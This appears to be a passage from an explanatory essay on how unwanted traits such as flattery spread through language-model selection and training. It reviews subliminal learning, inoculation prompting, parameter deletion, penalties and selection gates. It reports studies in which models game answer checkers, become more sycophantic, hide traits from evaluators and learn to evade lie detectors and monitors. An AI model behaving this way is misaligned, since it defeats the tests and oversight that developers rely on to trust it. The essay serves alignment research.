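Selection can act over many rounds only if traits pass from one model to the next. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured how well a trait survives this process when no one chooses among candidates in each generation. They trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls. Only these "teachers" were trained on text about owls. Each teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers kept only the answers made of digits and punctuation and used them to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy produced the numbers used to train the next, and so on for ten generations.

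This method relies on subliminal learning, an effect described by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that appear unrelated to that trait. Vo and colleagues asked every generation 20 questions that required choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. They also used a probe to measure how far a model's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction typical of owl-preferring teachers.

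| Generation | Answers that mention an owl | Probe reading, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so the trait had persisted through ten generations without any test rewarding it. In Price equation terms, there was no selection among models, and imperfect transmission reduced the trait. After the first generation, the rate of owl answers fell by about 10% of its value each generation. Weak selection can offset such losses. If selection had added 2.8 points each generation, as in the five-round example, and losses had continued at the same rate, the trait would have settled at about 27%.

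Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear without selection, though Vo and colleagues found that a curve levelling off at 23% fitted the rates somewhat better than one falling to zero. For two of the three lineages, the researchers picked teachers because most of their answers passed the filter. Among eight teachers trained alike, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and a lineage from the teacher with the lowest share did not transmit the preference. The results cover three favourable lineages and one harmless trait, and every student shared its teacher's starting model.

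Each student started from the original model, so the experiment could have missed trait growth that occurs when each generation continues training the previous generation's model. Vo and colleagues cite a similar study of seven traits, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, which also restarted from the base model. In most runs, the traits faded or held steady. In the few where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

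The probe suggested that some of the preference had become hidden. When the researchers removed the model's usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet the probe still gave a positive reading on every question. The probe also gave some positive readings in the lineage that had failed to transmit the preference, so these readings alone don't establish that a model has it. Vo and colleagues therefore added the tenth generation's internal change to the original model, without the system prompt. At the highest strength they report, the original model named owls in 19% of its answers. A developer who tested these students without the usual prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

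The choice of a student's checkpoint could also determine how much of the trait the next generation gets. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that such preferences could rise sharply and then reverse during a single student's training.

### When AI systems design their successors

In the cases so far, people or fixed programs produced the new candidates. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each system gets. That allocation is the system's fitness, because it determines how many descendants the system has.

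Without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean (Fisher's fundamental theorem), so it stops rising when the variation runs out. Biological theory usually assumes that mutations are small and random, but a self-designing system could produce a successor quite unlike itself. Harris represents the possible designs as an infinite branching tree. Each design has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, and no line returns to an earlier design. The model leaves out communication between systems and adjustment to human behaviour. It also leaves out any merging of two lines, so it has no equivalent of recombination.

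In this model, fitness can fall to zero if each system produces a single successor that is slightly worse. Long-run success depends on a lineage's growth over many generations. Suppose system A has a fitness of 2 but its descendants have 1, while system B has a fitness of 1 but its descendants have 1.5. After three generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and B's by 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, although a developer who compared only the first generation would have chosen A.

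Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever reproduces itself. Locked copies of a good design outgrow everything worse, so a failed redesign cannot undo earlier progress. If systems have only a fixed chance of producing some successor at least as fit, average fitness can still fluctuate indefinitely. In ordinary development, keeping the last winner among the next round's candidates would work similarly to locking, and would preserve the winner's unscored traits along with its score.

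The theorem implies that the expected level of a trait correlated with fitness approaches the trait's average among the fittest systems, provided that its average at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. Suppose flattery averages 29% among all designs but 45% among the fittest. Its expected level then approaches 45%, whether flattery itself improves fitness or only occurs alongside something that does. If flattery is less common among the fittest designs, its expected level falls.

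That expectation is an average over possible histories. If one lineage takes over, its members may share a level of the trait far from that average, as can happen with a neutral gene variant after a selective sweep. Harris also shows that the average can mislead when there is no limit to how much harm a system can do, because a rare disastrous system can outweigh all the good ones.

The paper's result about deception concerns direct selection. Harris assumes that a system's fitness has two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, which add together and are inherited independently. With locking and limited fitness, both parts approach their maximum. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This could remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, although systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. Objective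 tests would not remove a strict hitchhiker. A flattering system that also solved the most problems would still get the most computing power, and its successors could inherit the flattery.

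## Keeping the rewarded trait without the other

A developer who wants the skill of the step 900 checkpoint without its flattery can change any of the conditions that link the two. Changing the training data or its accompanying instructions weakens the correlation between flattery and the score. Merging models breaks up the winner instead of copying it whole. With penalties, gates or restricted indices, the developer can take flattery into account during training or in the final choice.

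### Changing the data

A strict hitchhiker spreads only while it predicts reward, so the most direct remedy is to change the data so that it no longer predicts reward. Reliability also matters for shortcuts. When Soubki and colleagues made users' hints correct at most a quarter of the time, none of their models learned to follow wrong hints.

Filtering is simple but wasteful. In the earlier example of four possible answers, 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones opened with a compliment. To reduce the share among correct answers to 20% by deleting examples, a developer would have to delete three quarters of the correct answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also points out that when wanted and unwanted behaviours occur together, filtering discards useful examples and may leave only a small clean set. Filtering doesn't always work, either. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space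 matters for AI safety*, an essay on what models learn about themselves in training, warns that filtered data can still pass on the trait, as the owl preference passed through lists of numbers.

Rewriting the answers avoids the waste. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a coding model that sometimes looked up a published fix for a bug instead of working one out. Its developers had the model review these cases, revise the faulty step and continue from the task description. They added the corrected examples to an intermediate training stage and found that this improved the model's alignment.

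Developers can also make it easier for a model to earn reward honestly. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. Every run on hard problems learned to use the loophole, but only 60% of runs on easier problems did. A model that can already solve half the problems earns plenty of reward for real solutions before it finds the loophole.

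Adding good examples to bad training data removes less misalignment than it appears to on standard questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, a model trained with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code left a similar weakness.

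In that mixture the good and bad examples looked quite different, so the model could learn to misbehave only around code. Making them more alike did not fully solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The models answered general questions normally, but sometimes gave harmful answers to questions about fishing trips or the sea. So good examples have to appear in the same contexts as the bad ones, or the context will predict the trait.

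*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes breaking such associations before reinforcement learning begins. A developer could continue pre-training on fictional documents in which, for example, fiercely competitive characters are no less honest than others. The essay calls the evidence for this general approach only suggestive, because no experiment has cleanly separated a change in a model's motives from a change in the actions it tries.

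### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, which the developer removes when the model is released. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the trained model used both in unrelated conversations. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect.

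The training data contained no English answers in capitals, so filtering could not have produced this result. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish answers unsurprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's general habits. In a separate experiment with insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour gave no protection.

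The method therefore depends on describing the trait well enough to elicit it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that inoculation works better the more strongly the instruction elicits the trait, and found that some instructions failed to do so, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The description can be general. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets by telling the model it was a malicious assistant. But someone must first suspect that the data will teach something bad, so inoculation is little help against a hitchhiking trait that nobody has noticed.

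Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models on arithmetic puzzles that they could pass by tampering with the program that checked the answers. With an inoculating instruction, the models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, and they almost stopped when the researchers removed the instruction. However, a model that cheats on nearly every puzzle gets little practice at solving them. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite evidence that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

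Africa and Holmes tested how often models agreed with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, a trait very close to the flattery in the running example. They compared ordinary training with stratified inoculation, a version of inoculation from *Don't Inoculate Everything* that adds clean examples without the instruction. Stratified inoculation reduced agreement from 30% to 18% in Qwen3.6-27B but made no difference in OLMo-3.1-32B, where agreement stayed at about 15%.

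After inoculation, a user can also bring the behaviour back by typing the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions with a similar form but the opposite meaning could do the same. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. For a model trained on reckless sports advice, this cut misaligned answers from 32% to 0.1% when someone typed the English instruction. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. It also failed to prevent agreement with wrong answers, where Qwen's rate was 27%, compared with 30% without treatment.

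Inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait. GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less reliably when Tan and colleagues inoculated it against Spanish, although the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem. Inoculating against flattery could likewise weaken any skill that shares a cause with flattery.

### Merging models and deleting parameters

Merging is the closest substitute for recombination, but averaging two models in a fixed proportion doesn't separate traits that change together. A more targeted approach is to find the change in parameters that produces the unwanted trait and subtract it. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues did this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They trained a copy of the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic text, then subtracted the resulting change in parameters from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the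 model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

A developer could try the same with flattery by training a copy of the model to flatter, then subtracting the resulting change in parameters from the original model. Success in reducing toxicity in an old, small model is weak evidence that this would work for a subtler trait in a modern chatbot. Subtraction would also remove part of any skill that uses the same parameters.

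Another approach is to keep the unwanted trait in separate parameters from the start. In a method called GRAFT, examples flagged as bad update a set of extra parameters, which the developer deletes before release. Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT with their own method, stratified inoculation, on a programming task. With ordinary training, Gemma-4-31B learned to write programs that simply returned the expected answers, and did so on 98.5% of new problems. GRAFT reduced this to 2.3% and stratified inoculation to 5.3%. When someone asked for the behaviour, the rate was 2.4% with GRAFT but rose to 80% with stratified inoculation. However, deleting the parameters left the GRAFT model much worse at solving the problems. It wrote correct programs for 32% of them, compared with 67% for the model trained with stratified inoculation.

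### Penalising the trait in training

A developer can also leave the association in place and subtract *λ* times the trait score from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. But the developer can only penalise a measurement of the trait, and training favours answers in which the trait is present but undetected.

In the four-answer example, 40% of all answers are correct and complimentary, and 10% are correct and plain. Suppose a detector misses the compliments in an eighth of the correct complimentary answers, because the praise is indirect, but catches all others. A correct answer gains one point, and a detected compliment loses one. Correct answers with indirect praise then score 1, the same as correct plain ones, and all other answers score less. If training treats these two kinds of answer alike, those with indirect praise grow from 5% of all answers to one third, and the plain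 ones grow from 10% to two thirds.

The detector then finds no flattery, although a third of the answers contain it. Without the penalty, 80% of answers would have contained flattery, so the penalty reduced it overall. But the penalty also raised undetectable flattery from 5% to 33%, and the developer can no longer use the detector to tell that the model still flatters.

Wong and colleagues saw both effects. They penalised answers flagged either by a second language model or by a probe that read the trained model's internal activity. Light penalties did not stop models from exploiting the loopholes. Heavier ones worked better but made evasion more likely, and 40% of runs under the harshest scheme produced models that gave only wrong answers. Simulated detectors that made mistakes at random often did better than real ones that were more accurate at the start, because random mistakes follow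 no pattern that models can learn to exploit.

In one experiment, Wong and colleagues studied how often a model agreed with patients whose suggested diagnoses were wrong half the time. The reward gave full marks for a correct answer and half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Simple penalties did little or nothing to reduce this sycophancy. A more capable judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier questions together reduced it by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, with no loss of accuracy. Still, they caution that no method they tried fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

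Training against a lie detector can reduce lying or teach models to evade the detector, depending on how good the detector is. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment on this by the research organisation FAR.AI. Models learned to evade detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.

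A fixed *λ* may also be too small early in training and needlessly large later. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes setting a ceiling for the unwanted behaviour and automatically raising *λ* when the measured level exceeds it and lowering *λ* when it does not. The developer then doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but behaviour that the measure misses will not raise *λ*.

### An index, a gate and a restricted index

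A developer can take the unwanted trait into account when choosing the final model, without training on it. Breeders have three rules for this. A weighted index subtracts a fixed amount from a candidate's score for each unit of the unwanted trait. A gate, which breeders call independent culling, rejects every candidate beyond a set limit on the trait and takes the best of the rest. Kempthorne and Nordskog's restricted index of 1959 maximises gain while holding one trait constant.

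The table applies them to five invented checkpoints from separate training runs. Score and flattery are percentages, and bold type marks each rule's choice.

| Checkpoint | Score | Flattery | Weighted index (score − 0.2 × flattery) | Gate (flattery at most 25%) | Restricted index (score − 0.4 × flattery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 58 | Passes | 56 |
| B | 67 | 20 | 63 | **Passes** | 59 |
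| C | 72 | 30 | 66 | Fails | **60** |
| D | 75 | 40 | **67** | Fails | 59 |
| E | **76** | 50 | 66 | Fails | 56 |

The score alone picks E. The weighted index picks D, which still flatters more than average because a weight of 0.2 is too small to offset the correlation. The gate picks B, which scores nine points lower than E. The restricted index picks C, whose flattery equals the average of the five.

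*Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* gives the restriction as a condition on predicted breeding values, which is that the index *I* must have no covariance with the inherited value *g<sub>k</sub>* of the restricted trait:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(I,g_k)=0.$$

A copied checkpoint keeps its whole trait level, so *g<sub>k</sub>* is simply its rate of flattery *z*. With score *x* and index *I* = *x* − *wz*, the condition becomes

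$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)-w\,\mathrm{Var}(z)=0,\qquad w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}=\frac{80}{200}=0.4.$$

For any number of traits, *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* gives the weights as

$$\beta=a-U\,(U^{\mathsf T}\Gamma U)^{-1}U^{\mathsf T}\Gamma a,$$

where *a* lists the value the breeder puts on each trait, *Γ* contains the traits' variances and covariances, and *U* picks out the restricted ones. With only a score and flattery, this gives a weight of −0.4 for flattery whatever value the developer first put on it. The restriction therefore removes the need to decide how many points of mathematics a point of flattery is worth. The developer still has to estimate the covariance, however, and five checkpoints are far too few for that.

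Holding flattery steady reduces the gain in score. If scores and traits are normally distributed with correlation *ρ*, the expected gain shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of what it would be without the restriction. At a correlation of 0.3, the loss is under 5%. At 0.96, the correlation in the table, it is 72%, because few checkpoints have much more skill than is typical for their level of flattery.

Restricting selection can also greatly reduce breeders' gains. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* found that unrestricted indices gained 13.5% more total merit than a restricted one when two desirable traits were negatively correlated, and 112.2% more when they were positively correlated. The loss is greatest when improving one trait would also have improved the other. A developer who wants high scores and little flattery faces a conflict between the two, as in the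 negatively correlated case, where the loss was smaller.

The restricted index holds flattery constant only on average, so a single winner can still flatter much more. A gate limits the winner's own flattery if the measurement is accurate, but it rejects a candidate that narrowly fails, however good that candidate is otherwise. Lanoy Hazel and Jay Lush showed in 1942 that, for this reason, a well-weighted index improves total merit at least as much as independent culling, which is the breeder's version of a gate. That favours an index for traits that more skill can make up for, but the developer needs a gate for a trait that no amount of skill would excuse.

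### A gate that excluded the top scorer

In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a gate when choosing a checkpoint of a small "editor" model. They trained the editor to adapt a harness, the program around a language model that controls its tools, memory and working steps, to each task. For one set of software problems, they chose among the editor's checkpoints by how many of 99 validation problems the adapted system solved.

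The checkpoint from step 60 had the best result, 52.5%, but the team excluded it because the editor's outputs had lost their variety. They measured variety by entropy, which is near zero when a model almost always produces the same output for a given prompt. Entropy was 0.066 at step 60, compared with about 0.45 to 0.59 at steps 10 to 50. The team instead used the best of the remaining checkpoints, step 10, which had a result of 49.5%.

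The gate reduced performance very little. The two results were 52 and 49 solved problems in a single run, a gap that could easily be luck. The exact cutoff did not matter, because any value between 0.07 and 0.45 would have excluded only step 60. On 150 new problems, the system with the step 10 editor solved 59.3%, against 56.7% with the unadapted harness. To find out whether the exclusion helped, the team would have to run the step 60 editor on the same problems, since an editor with little variety may still make good edits.

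### Choosing with a test and training on it

The meaning of a good test result depends on whether the test is used as a gate or a penalty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an argument that Matt MacDermott published in 2025. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as the developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

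MacDermott assumes the test is easy to fool, so a small change to the parameters can make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, training will tend to make that change, and the probability that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and trains another from a new idea, the 50% figure holds. This takes about five or six full training runs for each model that passes.

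The advantage depends on having some good candidates and a good test. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A published reply objects that training on a test can also produce more aligned models. The two effects multiply:

$$\text{odds after passing}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\text{odds before the test}.$$

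In MacDermott's example, passing the test raises the odds that a model is aligned ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, or from 10% to 50%. If training on the test made it worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off and would need only one run. According to the reply, this is most likely early in training, before a model's values have settled and while it is too weak to fool the test. A developer who can do only one run has even more reason to train on the test, because they can't discard a failed model and try again.

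According to the reply, the candidates may also not be independent, because training ideas tend to come from the same people and rest on the same assumptions. They may therefore succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. The failures are evidence that none of the ideas work, so a developer who keeps trying until something passes is ignoring the most informative results.

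Reusing a test also makes it more likely that a bad model will pass by chance. If 20 independent models are all misaligned, the probability that at least one passes MacDermott's test is 88%. Similarly, suppose a gate on flattery passes any checkpoint that flatters on 25 or fewer of 100 prompts. A checkpoint whose true rate is 30% has a 16% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints, each on its own prompts, at least one will probably pass. A second test with new prompts would catch most of these errors, because each checkpoint has less than a 3% chance of passing both.

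Even so, choosing between models a few times applies much less pressure than training does. Picking one of ten independent models makes any outcome at most ten times as likely, so a very rare way of fooling the test stays rare among the winners. Thousands of training updates could make it common. The difference is smaller when the developer uses each test result to design the next candidate, or starts each round from the last model that passed, because the next model may inherit whatever fooled the test.

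*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some tests and keeping others for evaluation only. An experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that this may not be enough. After they trained models against one AI judge, its accuracy on those models fell by 43 percentage points. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 points. A test kept out of training remains useful only if its weaknesses differ from those of the tests used in training.
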